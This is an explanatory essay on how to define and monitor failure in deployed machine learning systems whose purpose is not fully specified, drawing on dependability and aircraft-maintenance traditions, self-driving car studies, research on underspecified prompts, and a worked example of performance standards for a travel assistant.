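# Defining and monitoring failure in deployed machine learning systems whose purpose is not fully specified

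## What does it mean for a system to fail?

In engineering, a machine, program or part fails when it no longer does something it is meant to do. Engineers try to define failure exactly because they count failures to work out how reliable a product is and when to repair it. The exactness usually comes from a specification, which states what a system must do in each situation it may meet. If a program should return the square root of 9 and it returns 4, engineers can tell that it has failed without asking users for their opinion.

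Machine learning systems fit this picture badly. Their developers collect examples and run a training program that derives the desired behaviour from them, rather than writing that behaviour out as instructions. For many of the tasks people give these systems, such as spotting a tumour in a scan or answering a customer's question, no one has a complete statement of the right output for every input, so it is unclear what would count as a failure. Two older engineering traditions help, although they define failure differently. The dependability tradition developed around fault-tolerant computers, and the maintenance tradition developed around airliners.

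### Fault, error and failure

In 1980, a joint committee of two professional bodies began developing a common vocabulary for computer engineers. Jean-Claude Laprie published a synthesis in 1985, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published a much fuller version in 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In that paper, "dependability" covers reliability, safety, availability and several related properties.

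In this vocabulary, a system's function is what people intend it to do, and its service is the behaviour its users perceive. Users can be people or other machines. Service is correct when it implements the function. A *failure* is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A *fault* is whatever investigators judge to have caused the error.

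That last definition is deliberately hedged because one can always ask for a further cause: the number was wrong because the code was wrong, the code was wrong because the programmer was tired, and so on. In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell use "fault" for the point where the questioning stops, and they accept that a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will stop at different points.

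A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and produces an error. The error may then spread through the system's state, or it may vanish, for instance because the program overwrites an incorrect value before using it. The system fails only when the error alters the service it delivers. Since most systems are parts of larger ones, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system, where it can lead to further errors and failures.

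A software accident in 2024 had every link in this chain. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program, called the sensor, that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. In February the company added a new type of detection rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had no effect for five months because every such rule the company sent out had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value. The tests used a wildcard there too. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required something specific in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between two processes, the sensor read past the end of its list of 20 values, and the computer crashed.

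In Laprie's terms, the mismatch between 21 and 20 was a fault, and so was the lack of any check that the sensor stayed within its list. Both lay dormant from February until the new rule activated them in July. The error was the invalid memory reference inside the sensor, and the failure was the crash. For a business that ran on those computers, the crash was a fault in a larger system.

Anyone can see that a crashed computer has failed, but the engineers needed the definition file to decide which side of the mismatch was wrong. The file specified 21 inputs, so they changed the code to supply 21. An automatic validator had let through the rule that caused the crash because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would receive all 21 inputs, as the definition required.

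Some writers in this tradition define failure solely as a departure from the specification. *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (De Florio, 2000) summarises Laprie's model this way, and defines a specification as an agreed description of the system's response to any input from any starting state, including how soon the response must come. Avižienis and colleagues are more careful and judge failure against the system's function, because a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification.

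The earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues traces such a case from fault to failure. A specifier forgets to describe something that the system should do, and programmers build what the document describes. The system fails when a user supplies an input that needs the missing part. People may recognise such an event as a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and the 2004 paper concedes that failures can be "subjective and disputable". This tradition therefore doesn't judge failure by the written specification alone. Still, it treats the omission as a defect in a document, which suggests that somebody could have written the document properly.

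The meanings of "fault", "error" and "failure" vary between fields. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that standards differ in how they define all three, and adopts an international software vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, nearly the reverse of Laprie's order. "Silent failure" also has two meanings. In the 2004 taxonomy it means that the system delivers no service at all. People who run machine learning systems mostly use it for a failure that produces no error message, alarm or other signal that reaches a person able to act. The nearest term in the taxonomy is "unsignaled failure".

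### Failure as an unsatisfactory condition

The maintenance tradition starts from the people who depend on the equipment. Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978) describes a method of planning maintenance that developed over two decades at United Airlines, where they worked. The US Department of Defense paid for the report, hoping to use the method on military equipment, and later practitioners reduced the method to seven questions. Nowlan and Heap complained that planners had spent years asking at what age parts fail but had hardly asked what a failure is.

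Nowlan and Heap define a failure as "an unsatisfactory condition", and add that it must be unsatisfactory to a particular user. They wanted the definition to be broad enough to include cases where the equipment still works, such as a car engine that runs smoothly but burns a lot of oil, or a bald tyre that still holds air. In their view, whether these have failed depends on the consequences of the condition in the operating context, meaning where people use the equipment, who uses it and what for. High oil consumption in an aircraft engine may pose no problem on short and medium flights, but the same rate would exhaust the supply on a long flight, so the engine would have failed only for the long flight.

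Maintenance cannot rest on that judgement alone, because mechanics cannot debate whether each engine's condition is satisfactory. Nowlan and Heap therefore require each organisation to set an unambiguous boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory for each item. This boundary is a performance standard, and a *functional failure* is the inability of an item to meet a specified performance standard. The term covers items that have stopped working altogether and items that work less well than their users require.

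To list the functional failures of an item, one first has to list its functions, and it is easy to leave some out. Pilots use an aeroplane's brakes to stop, but also to slow down gradually and to steer on the ground by braking the wheels on one side harder than the other. The system also has to prevent skidding. Each of these functions can fail while the others still work. Someone who lists only stopping will identify only one functional failure, the inability to stop, and a maintenance plan based on that list will contain no check for the loss of the other functions.

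Some functional failures are preceded by a *potential failure*, an identifiable physical condition which indicates that the functional failure is imminent. On certain jet engines, the turbine blades work loose in their mounts before they break away. The engine runs normally with loose blades, so the crew has no reason to suspect a problem, but a mechanic who turns the turbine slowly and feels the blades with a probe can find the looseness and have the engine taken off the aircraft. A potential failure can also be a milder degree of the failure itself. Airlines retread their tyres, so one function of the tread is to protect the body of the tyre underneath. That function has failed once wear has made retreading impossible, even if the tyre still rolls. The potential failure is a lesser depth of wear, chosen to leave a margin before that point.

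Other failures go unnoticed even after they have happened. Nowlan and Heap call a function *evident* if the operating crew will notice its loss during normal duties, and *hidden* otherwise. The fire detector in an aircraft engine has a hidden function. It is active whenever the engine runs, but it gives no indication unless there is a fire, so a failed detector and a working one look the same from the cockpit. The fire extinguisher's function is also hidden, but because it sits idle, and the crew learns whether it works only when they try to use it. A failed detector does no direct harm, but it exposes the aircraft to a multiple failure, in which a fire breaks out and nobody receives a warning.

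Both vocabularies can describe the accident at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the miss to a software problem that made a tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Laprie's chain fits well enough, since the software problem was the fault, the growing inaccuracy was the error, and the failure came when the system looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. In Nowlan and Heap's terms, the operating context had changed while the software stayed the same, because nobody had expected a Patriot to run continuously for long periods. The growing inaccuracy was also very close to what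 they call a potential failure, because somebody could have measured it before it mattered.

### A specification or a judgement

The dependability and maintenance traditions overlap more than their definitions suggest, since both can produce a written standard and both take users' complaints into account. But dependability work starts with a function that somebody can describe, and engineers measure the service against that description. If users object to a service that matches the description, the engineers correct the description. In maintenance work, a person first finds a condition unsatisfactory, and the search for a standard that captures the objection comes afterwards.

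A performance standard also requires less detail than a specification. An airline can state how much oil an engine may burn in an hour without stating what every part of the engine must do at every moment. Similarly, people can set a standard for a system whose correct behaviour they could never write down case by case. This is the main reason a report on aircraft maintenance is useful to anyone running a trained model.

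A drawback of this approach is that it makes failure relative. Nowlan and Heap admit that a failure to one organisation is not necessarily a failure to another, and that revising a definition changes the reported failure rate even though the equipment is the same. They also describe an ongoing dispute between airlines and manufacturers. A manufacturer accepts responsibility only for the conditions it designed for, so when airlines report what they saw, it responds with what they should have seen. A good specification would settle many of these arguments.

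Nowlan and Heap's definition may also overlook people who are not users. Khlaaf argues that safety concerns the harm a system does to others, even when it works as its builders intended, and that engineers should treat this separately from whether the system satisfies its stakeholders. For example, a bank might be satisfied with a lending model that treats applicants unfairly. Nowlan and Heap put safety first among the consequences of failure, but they have in mind the loss of the aircraft and the people on board. Their definition meets Khlaaf's objection only if "user" covers everyone who has to rely on the system, including loan applicants.

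### How developers make and deploy a trained model

In supervised learning, the most common method, developers start from a training dataset in which each input comes with a *label*, the correct answer for that input. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aerospace, rail and car industries, describes how developers then choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the label. An optimisation program adjusts the parameters to make the loss on the training data small. In the offline form of this method, training ends before deployment, when the finished function is used on new inputs that arrive without labels. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained with the next piece of a text as the label, and developers later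 train them further on judgements of their answers. For a deployed chatbot, a label is often a trusted judgement of whether an output was acceptable.

Suppose a company trains an email filter on messages that its staff have marked as spam or genuine. It then tries the filter on 1,000 other marked messages, and the filter gets 30 of them wrong. If each mistake costs 1 and each right answer costs 0, the average loss is 0.03. This is an estimate of the filter's *risk*, its average loss over the cases it receives. In symbols, for a model h, an input x with label y, and a loss function ℓ,

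R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over all the cases that the model meets in use. The estimate of 3% holds only as long as new messages resemble the 1,000 in the test. If the company opens an office in Brazil and messages in Portuguese start to arrive, there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data behind the model and the data it now receives. The filter may cope perfectly well. The shift is *harmful* only if it makes the filter's performance unacceptably worse, and what is unacceptable depends on a performance standard that somebody has to set.

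Laprie's chain is awkward to apply here. If the risk climbs to 12% after the Brazilian office opens, the code and parameters have not changed, so an engineer looking for a broken part will not find one. Delseny and colleagues also warn that "error" in machine learning refers to distances between functions, such as the gap between the trained function and the best one the training data would have allowed, rather than to a bad internal state, as it does for Laprie.

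Nowlan and Heap's terms carry over more easily. Keeping spam out is an evident function of the filter, since staff see the spam in their inboxes when it fails. Letting genuine mail through is a hidden function, because when the filter discards a customer's order, the inbox looks the same as if the customer had never written.

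## Why is the intended function of a learned system incompletely specified?

The company with the email filter never wrote a definition of spam. A complete definition would have been hard to write because the same newsletter can be junk to one employee and useful to another.

Gaps in the specification have three sources. Some tasks are hard to define. Even when the task is clear, training does not fully determine the model's behaviour. People who instruct a language model in ordinary language also leave out much of what they want.

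### Tasks that resist definition

Carmakers ran into this problem early because they already had strict rules for software. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements from the hazards, refine them in stages until each piece of software has its own, and check each stage against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out that this procedure presupposes complete requirements. Following an earlier paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, they ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is.

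Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair and a child on a scooter, whom a car must also avoid. People recognise all of these without a rule. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can specify such human categories only in part, and that examples must supply the rest. Developers use machine learning for the same reason.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not a specification. A specification such as "return the square root of any positive number" covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it, and nothing guarantees that they represent the rest. Dangerous situations are rare, so the set may contain few of them. Training also does not amount to checking, because it fits the model to the examples, and a good match with them mostly shows that the fitting worked.

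ISO 26262 lists dozens of methods for verifying and testing software. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of these would remain usable if a model lacked a specification or was opaque, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can understand the model's inner workings. If there is a specification but the model is opaque, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

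One way forward is to ask for less than a full specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, holds that nobody can specify the correct output for every input in any but the most trivial applications, and proposes constraints on the model's behaviour instead. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" then becomes a series of decisions. Engineers must say which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the model should still detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Burton writes the result as a contract. For every input i,

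A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A is a set of assumptions about the driving conditions, M(i) is the system's output and G is a guarantee about that output. Since no one can prove this for every possible street scene, he relaxes it to a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable success rate.

This is a performance standard of the kind that Nowlan and Heap wanted for aircraft parts. Burton admits that any measured failure rate is an approximation, because the probability depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads, which nobody knows exactly. The deeper difficulty is that someone still has to answer the original question of which characteristics make something a pedestrian.

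Perception is the easier case because engineers can compare a detector's output with what was in the road. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that no such ground truth exists for predicting what other road users will do or for planning the car's own route. An oncoming car might turn or go straight, so a good prediction allows for both, and it isn't wrong merely because only one of them happened.

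### Failures in which nothing is broken

A car can therefore do something dangerous even when every part works. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with this case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's definitions. The central one is *functional insufficiency*, which has two forms. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the technology can do.

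Czarnecki and Kuwajima give examples of insufficient specification and insufficient performance. The specification is insufficient if the developers specified too little braking for some situation, because the car will then brake too little even when it works as designed. It is also insufficient if they set a detector's range too short for the roads where the car will drive. The detector's performance is insufficient if it misses too many obstacles within its range.

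Like a dormant fault in Laprie's chain, an insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition* activates it. For a missed obstacle, the triggering condition includes the obstacle and whatever else made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. Harm then depends on the rest of the scene. A car that fails to brake on an empty road hurts nobody, and a detector that misses an obstacle in a single video frame may leave plenty of time to brake harder. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, even full braking will come too late.

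Some of the robotaxi incidents that Koopman and Widen collected fit these categories well. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. These cases often involved no crash. A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation may stop where it is to avoid hitting anything, and so block a fire engine. That looks like an insufficiency of specification, because stopping was the intended behaviour. In another incident, a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because the robotaxi's software tracked only the front half of the bus. That looks like a performance insufficiency.

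Gaps in the specification are harder to distinguish from poor performance when a component is learned. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a person in a carnival costume. The developers may have failed to specify that people in costume count as pedestrians, or the detector may have missed someone whom everyone would have counted. Both descriptions are reasonable without a full definition of "pedestrian", but the choice between them affects whether engineers rewrite a requirement or collect more pictures.

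Koopman and Widen also question the standard's assumption that developers can make their specifications complete enough before the car goes on sale. ISO 21448 asks developers to search for unknown dangerous scenarios by repeated testing. But *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) argues that traffic contains so many kinds of unusual situation that together they make up a large part of daily driving, although each is rare. Cars also stay on the road for years while traffic changes around them. Developers therefore cannot remove every insufficiency before release.

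### How many disengagements came from faults?

Evidence on how often systems fail with nothing broken comes mainly from California, which used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every *disengagement*. A disengagement occurred when a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver needed to take over. Hanselaar and colleagues state that 14% of the disengagements investigated came from faults and 69% from functional insufficiencies, in which nothing was broken.

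The figures come from *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024), first presented at a conference in April 2023. All four people who wrote *The Safety Shell* also worked on this study, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. They write that insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did, which agrees with 69 to 14. The remaining disengagements include cases in which the car correctly handed over control by itself and no hazard arose.

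The split depends heavily on what the companies chose to write. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where a report clearly claimed one, so a report that described what the car did wrong but left out the bug behind it would probably have been counted in the other category. They acknowledge that many reports were ambiguous, and partly for that reason they also watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours in all. They found 71 scenarios in which the car's picture of the road or its plan was deficient, and the car did not warn of an internal fault in any of them. They judged that 62 of the 71 could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or if other road users had behaved differently.

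To decide whether the car's behaviour was deficient, they compared it with the physical surroundings, traffic rules and human intuition. They needed intuition for cases such as a car that drives too cautiously. Such a car breaks no rule and misses no object, but a person watching can tell that the driving is wrong.

Reports from the following two years are an even weaker basis for finding causes. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found distinct descriptions in only 4% of these reports. Drivers had initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, sometimes just to be careful. The researchers sorted the known causes into categories, of which wrong predictions about other road users were the most common at about 24%. They warned, however, that these labels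 mostly describe insufficiencies because the reports did not reveal root causes. The 14% and 69% are therefore a fair summary of what companies told California about 2021, but a shaky measurement of why self-driving cars fail.

Nobody will be able to repeat the count in the same form on new data, because California's new rules have companies report system failures instead. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the rules to 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. It isn't clear that a detector in perfect order has malfunctioned or degraded when it fails to recognise someone in a costume.

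### What training leaves open

Even when the task is clear and the labels are right, a system may learn one of several possible functions without anyone having decided which. For example, two email filters trained on the same messages might each misclassify 30 of the 1,000 test messages, although one relies on typical English phrases in the text and the other on the sender's address. Their estimated risk is identical, so a company has no reason to prefer either. When messages in Portuguese arrive, the first filter may fail while the second still works.

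Researchers at Google described this problem in 2020 under the name *underspecification*. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarizes it as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their training procedure enforces. Standard practice enforces accuracy on *held-out* data, which comes from the same collection as the training examples but isn't used in training. Many different models can pass that test, and which one training produces may depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order in which it receives the examples.

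The group tested this by training 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored almost the same on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on images with common forms of damage, such as motion blur or pixelation, and on some of these tests the scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard test. A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when the researchers changed the seed in its final stage of training.

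The same problem appears in medical models. Models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more on pictures from a new type of camera than the standard test suggested. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types changed with the seed. In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, the seed affected how much they relied on signs of how the hospital was operating rather than signs of the patient's health. Models that rely on the former may be less accurate at a hospital that works differently.

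In these experiments, the code ran properly, the labels were sound and each model passed its test. D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests that measure the other properties developers care about, such as performance on a new camera. These tests cover only requirements that somebody has thought of, and D'Amour and Heller expect developers to revise them repeatedly because requirements and the world both change. The experiments don't show how often deployed models go wrong because of untested requirements, since the researchers picked the stress tests to expose differences.

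This work predates today's language models, but a similar problem arises with them. A company that builds on someone else's language model regularly receives a new version, which may score better on everything the company tests and still behave differently on things it never thought to ask for. Although more than a random seed has changed, the company is in the same position as a hospital that receives one of 50 apparently equal models.

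### What instructions leave out

Developers who build a product on a language model often don't train the model. They write a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in prompts as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Its example is a travel adviser whose prompt asks for a friendly tone and forbids bookings, but doesn't mention visas or weather. If a user asks for a week in China in July, the prompt allows the model either to suggest checking the visa rules or to leave them out.

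Yang and colleagues tested whether model outputs meet requirements that the prompt omits. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they drew up 20 plausible requirements from real prompts, suggestions from a language model, and mistakes in smaller models' answers. Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. Scripts and a language model then checked each output against both the stated and the omitted requirements. In a sample that people also checked, the language model's judgments matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

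The main comparison covered Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, they met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out, and in the worst case 93.1% less often.

The averages combine kinds of requirement that models meet at very different rates. Models met 70.7% of unstated format requirements almost always, perhaps because their makers had already trained them to open with a summary or to avoid strange characters. They did so for 22.9% of *conditional* requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather when it would spoil the trip. Developers seem to put their effort in the wrong place, since only 14.3% of the requirements in real prompts were conditional, and models met 65.2% of the requirements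 in real prompts without being told.

Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of gpt-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Product descriptions from the August 2024 version of gpt-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May version. A developer who had not asked for easy skimming in the prompt would have lost it without changing the prompt.

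Newer models have superseded all of these, and the experiment covered only 60 requirements and prompts that the researchers assembled themselves, so the exact percentages should not be applied to models of late 2026. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer test, though it addresses a somewhat different question. It studied research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. In the logs of three junior researchers, it found 176 cases in which a user reworded a question after seeing the answer and added something missing from the first attempt. Users added the scope, such as a period or a country, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

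They then removed or blurred details of these kinds in questions from three existing benchmarks, and scored the agents' reports against what the full questions asked for. The agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools. Omitting even one key detail, such as the scope or a technical term, significantly lowered the scores. The citations still supported the reports about as well as before, so a user who checked them could miss that the report answered a different question from the one they had in mind.

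A model could remedy this by asking, but Wen and colleagues found that agents struggled to recognise when a question lacked critical information, and often went ahead without asking even when they did recognise it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on shorter factual questions after removing the thing each question was about. The models sought clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

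Disagreement among a model's repeated answers is another possible warning sign that a request is ambiguous, but an unreliable one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. Answers varied more on average when the task description omitted something. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved the same way. These programs followed one reading of the task, so the output contained no hint that there were others.

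Comparing different models exposes more of the ambiguity. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites an experiment called Orchid, in which two programs written for an ambiguous task behaved differently on 28% of inputs when they came from the same model and on 57% when they came from different models. Many behaviors that the developer left unspecified therefore depend on the choice of model.

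### Would longer specifications help?

It often helps for developers to write down more of what they want. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated only that requirement, so a developer who knows that visas matter should mention them in the prompt.

Models follow stated requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. With 19 requirements in the prompt, average satisfaction fell to 85.0% for gpt-4o and 79.7% for Llama, which is 19 points below the level for a single requirement. Some requirements plainly conflicted, such as making a description easy to skim while avoiding formatting. Twenty requirements make 190 pairs, and any pair may conflict in some situation that the developer didn't foresee. But satisfaction also fell for requirements with no obvious conflict, such as "use analogies and examples",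 which dropped by 81.3% on gpt-4o.

This part of the study has probably aged the most. Yang and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the models' limited ability to follow instructions, and the drop was smaller for the stronger of the two models. A model of 2026 may handle 19 requirements easily. A more capable model can also make better guesses about requirements a user left out, but when two users send the same words and want different things, no single guess suits both.

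A longer description of a task also isn't always better, because the added detail can mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 47 programming problems on which at least two models went from failing to passing, and no model got worse, when the experimenters made the description vaguer or removed part of it. These are a small minority of the benchmark's problems, which number about a thousand, and a few of the 47 may be luck.

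AI companies also write long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes system prompts, the standing instructions that its Claude models receive before a conversation starts. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave across all their uses. Documents like these can settle general matters, such as what a model should do when a developer and a user give it conflicting instructions, but not whether a travel adviser should bring up visas, because that depends on the product and its customers. The more general a principle is, the more work it takes to decide what it requires in a particular case.

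A more promising approach is to keep two lists. The first contains everything the developer wants, and the system is tested against all of it, with automated checks where possible. The second is the prompt, which states only what the current model fails to do without being told. Yang and colleagues tried a version of this, using a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. It raised average satisfaction of the requirements by 3.8% and made the prompts 41% to 45% shorter. When a new model arrives, the developer tests it against the full list again and adjusts the prompt. Requirements dropped from the prompt stay on the full list, so the developer can notice if an update breaks one.

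This makes the full list the closest thing the system has to a specification, and a program can't decide what belongs on it. Yang and colleagues asked three people per task to choose the requirements that mattered. The three did not always agree, and the researchers kept every requirement that at least one of them chose, reasoning that people who depend on a system have different priorities.

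## How can failure be defined by what users care about?

A full list of what people want from a system has to come from people, and the people Yang and colleagues asked did not always agree. Maintenance planners face much the same task with every new machine. They follow a set procedure called reliability-centred maintenance, which starts with what the owner needs the machine to do before considering what might break.

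### The seven questions

Nowlan and Heap's procedure now has a general standard, known as JA1011, from the engineering standards body SAE. SAE's *Evaluation Criteria for Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Processes* (2009) addresses any organisation with physical assets to manage, and sets minimum criteria for a method that claims the name. ReliaSoft's *RCM Background*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, lists the seven questions that such a method must answer. Slightly simplified, they are:

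1. What are the item's functions, and how well must it perform each one in its present operating context?
2. In what ways can it fail to perform them?
3. What causes each of those failures?
4. What happens when each failure occurs?
5. How does each failure matter?
6. What should people do to predict or prevent it?
7. What should they do if no such measure is suitable?

Questions 1 and 2 define failure, and a team can answer both without knowing how the item works inside. That makes them useful for trained models, whose inner workings are often obscure.

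A team that has described well what a system must do has nearly defined how it can fail. In ReliaSoft's example, a hydraulic system must provide a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, give or take 200, so it fails if the pressure exceeds 3,200 or drops below 2,800. Providing too much counts as a failure, and so does doing something nobody intended. ReliaSoft also advises the team to agree, before the analysis starts, on its definitions of failure and the conditions it will consider, such as a range of temperatures.

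### A travel assistant worked through

Suppose a travel agency's website has an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant plans trips from customers' descriptions but can't book them. Most customers plan weeks ahead, and few check the answer before they pay for flights. These facts are part of the operating context and affect how strict the standards need to be. If only the agency's staff used the assistant, a missing visa warning would matter less, because the staff would look up the rules anyway.

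The agency writes down three functions, a standard for each, and the failed states that follow. The figures are only illustrations.

| Function | Standard | Failed states |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a usable itinerary | The customer could follow at least 90% of itineraries as written, within their dates and budget | No itinerary; a closed museum or an impossible connection; a plan over budget; a plan too crowded to follow |
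| Warn about entry requirements | A correct warning in at least 98% of conversations where the traveller needs a visa or other document; a false warning in at most 3% of the rest | No warning; a wrong warning; a warning that arrives after the customer has paid; a warning about a visa the traveller doesn't need |
| Suggest nothing dangerous | No suggestion that an experienced travel agent would expect to put the customer at serious risk | Any such suggestion, such as a mountain road in avalanche season |

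A customer who finds a museum closed loses an afternoon, so the agency tolerates one flawed itinerary in ten. A missed visa can ruin the whole holiday, so the agency tolerates far fewer missed warnings. The functions also have to balance each other, because an assistant that refused every question would never suggest anything dangerous but would produce no itineraries. An assistant that warned everybody about visas would never miss a warning, so the second standard also limits false warnings.

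The agency then has to decide what to count. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that a single answer may be the right unit for a narrow service, whereas settling a billing dispute can take several turns. The agency should probably count conversations, because a warning in the assistant's third message can be as useful as one in its first. It must also decide whether a conversation the customer abandons halfway is a failure. Zhao distinguishes the failure itself from anyone's judgement of it. If the agency checks warnings against an outdated list of visa rules, it will record some failures that never happened and miss some that did.

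Answering the other five questions turns the definition into a plan. If the assistant misses a visa warning, the cause might be a prompt that never mentions visas, or a model trained before the rules changed. The effect is that an airline turns the customer away at the airport. This matters because the customer loses the trip. It also matters because the function is hidden, so someone who gets no warning has no reason to think one was due. As a precaution, the agency could run the assistant every week on test trips with known visa rules. If that isn't good enough, the agency can redesign the system so that ordinary software looks up the rules and inserts the warning.

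### Each output, the average or each group

The standard for dangerous suggestions applies to each output separately. This suits severe harm, because thousands of good answers to other people do not help a customer caught in an avalanche. Some tests of professional work also judge each output separately. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark on which one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score to zero on the main measure.

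A limit on each output is less helpful for deciding whether to keep a system running. If the assistant makes a dangerous suggestion once in 100,000 conversations and handles 100,000 a month, the agency should expect about one such suggestion a month. The agency should treat each one as a failure and investigate it, but whether to withdraw the assistant depends on the rate at which they occur.

The standard for itineraries limits the average failure rate, so it allows some individual failures. That seems right when a failure wastes an afternoon. But an average can be misleading if it includes credit for partly correct outputs. Suppose an itinerary has to meet 20 requirements and the assistant meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The average over requirements is 98%, but only about 67% of itineraries (0.98²⁰) meet all 20, so a customer who needs all 20 will get an inadequate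 itinerary about a third of the time.

The gap can be much wider on real tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on a test built from weeks of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, since replaced by newer versions, met a higher share of the grading criteria than any other model tested, but it met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks.

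An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system hardly works. Suppose the traveller needs an entry warning in 10,000 of the travel assistant's conversations in a month. In most of them the traveller has a national passport, but in some the traveller has a refugee travel document, for which the entry rules often differ.

| Travellers | Conversations needing a warning | Missed warnings | Correct warnings |
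|---|---|---|---|
| With national passports | 9,600 | 96 | 99% |
| With refugee travel documents | 400 | 100 | 75% |
| All | 10,000 | 196 | 98.04% |

The assistant meets its 98% standard. Yet it fails one refugee in four, and that small group suffers more missed warnings than everyone else put together. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 75% = 98.04%.

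A result with a weight of only 0.04 barely changes the total, even if it is terrible. If the standard is an average success rate of S, a group that makes up a share w of the cases can have a failure rate as high as (1 − S)/w without breaching it, provided that the assistant never fails anyone else. Under a 98% standard, the assistant could fail a group that makes up 2% of cases every time and still pass.

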